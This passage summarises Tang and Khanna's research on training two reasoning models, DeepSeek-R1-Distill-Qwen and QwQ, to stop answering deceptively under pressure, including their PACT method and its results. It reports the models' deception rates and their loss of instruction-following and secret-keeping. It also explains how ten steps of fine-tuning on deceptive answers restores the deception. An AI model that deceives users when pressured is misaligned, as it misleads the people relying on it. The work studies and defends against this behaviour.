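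Tang and Khanna tested several ways of training on these pairs, using two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and QwQ. Training the DeepSeek model only to make the deceptive answers less likely reduced its rate of deception on new questions from 50.4% to 25%. Training each model to give its neutral answer under pressure reduced the rate to 2.5% for DeepSeek and 0.7% for QwQ, but both models then began to ignore their instructions more generally. Each kept only 2 of the 30 secrets it was asked to keep, such as a surprise planned for somebody. Before this training, DeepSeek had kept 28, and QwQ had kept 27 or 28 in different runs.

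Their own method, PACT, avoids most of this damage. The model learns to note the pressure in its reasoning and decide not to let it affect the answer. It also practises following harmless instructions, such as playing a role or keeping a secret. The table shows the results on questions that weren't used in training:

| | DeepSeek, before | DeepSeek, after PACT | QwQ, before | QwQ, after PACT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
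| Deceptive answers | 50.4% | 2.5% | 66.6% | 1.0% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 28 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

The effect also spread to kinds of pressure that were rare in the training pairs, though less completely. Tang and Khanna tested this with the simpler method that teaches the neutral answer. On questions where an assigned persona gave the model a reason to lie, the share of lies fell from 44% to 21% in one model and from 35% to 18% in the other.

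The improvement was easy to undo. Tang and Khanna trained the PACT models for ten steps on deceptive answers from the forget set. By an automatic check, which counts somewhat more answers as deceptive than the audited figures above, deception rose from 2.9% to 59.3% in QwQ and from 6.8% to 78.6% in the DeepSeek model. Training on ten deceptive answers to questions the models hadn't seen before had much the same effect. The same ten steps made the original models deceptive on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly, which suggests that the treated models had kept much of the old tendency and were quickly recovering it. Tests also found that the pressure was still detectable in the treated models' activations, and that the training had mainly added a correction in the later layers.

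Ordinary further training did less harm. When Tang and Khanna trained treated models for 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, deception stayed low. The main risk therefore comes from someone who has the weights and wants to restore the tendency, so it matters most for models that anyone can download.

Tang and Khanna also tried simulating such an attack during training, again with the simpler method. After ten steps of the real attack on answers from the forget set, the deception rate was only 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in the DeepSeek model. But the protection failed in QwQ after 25 steps, and in both models when the attacker used three times the expected learning rate. Training with the simulated attack also made the models even less likely to consider the user in their reasoning.
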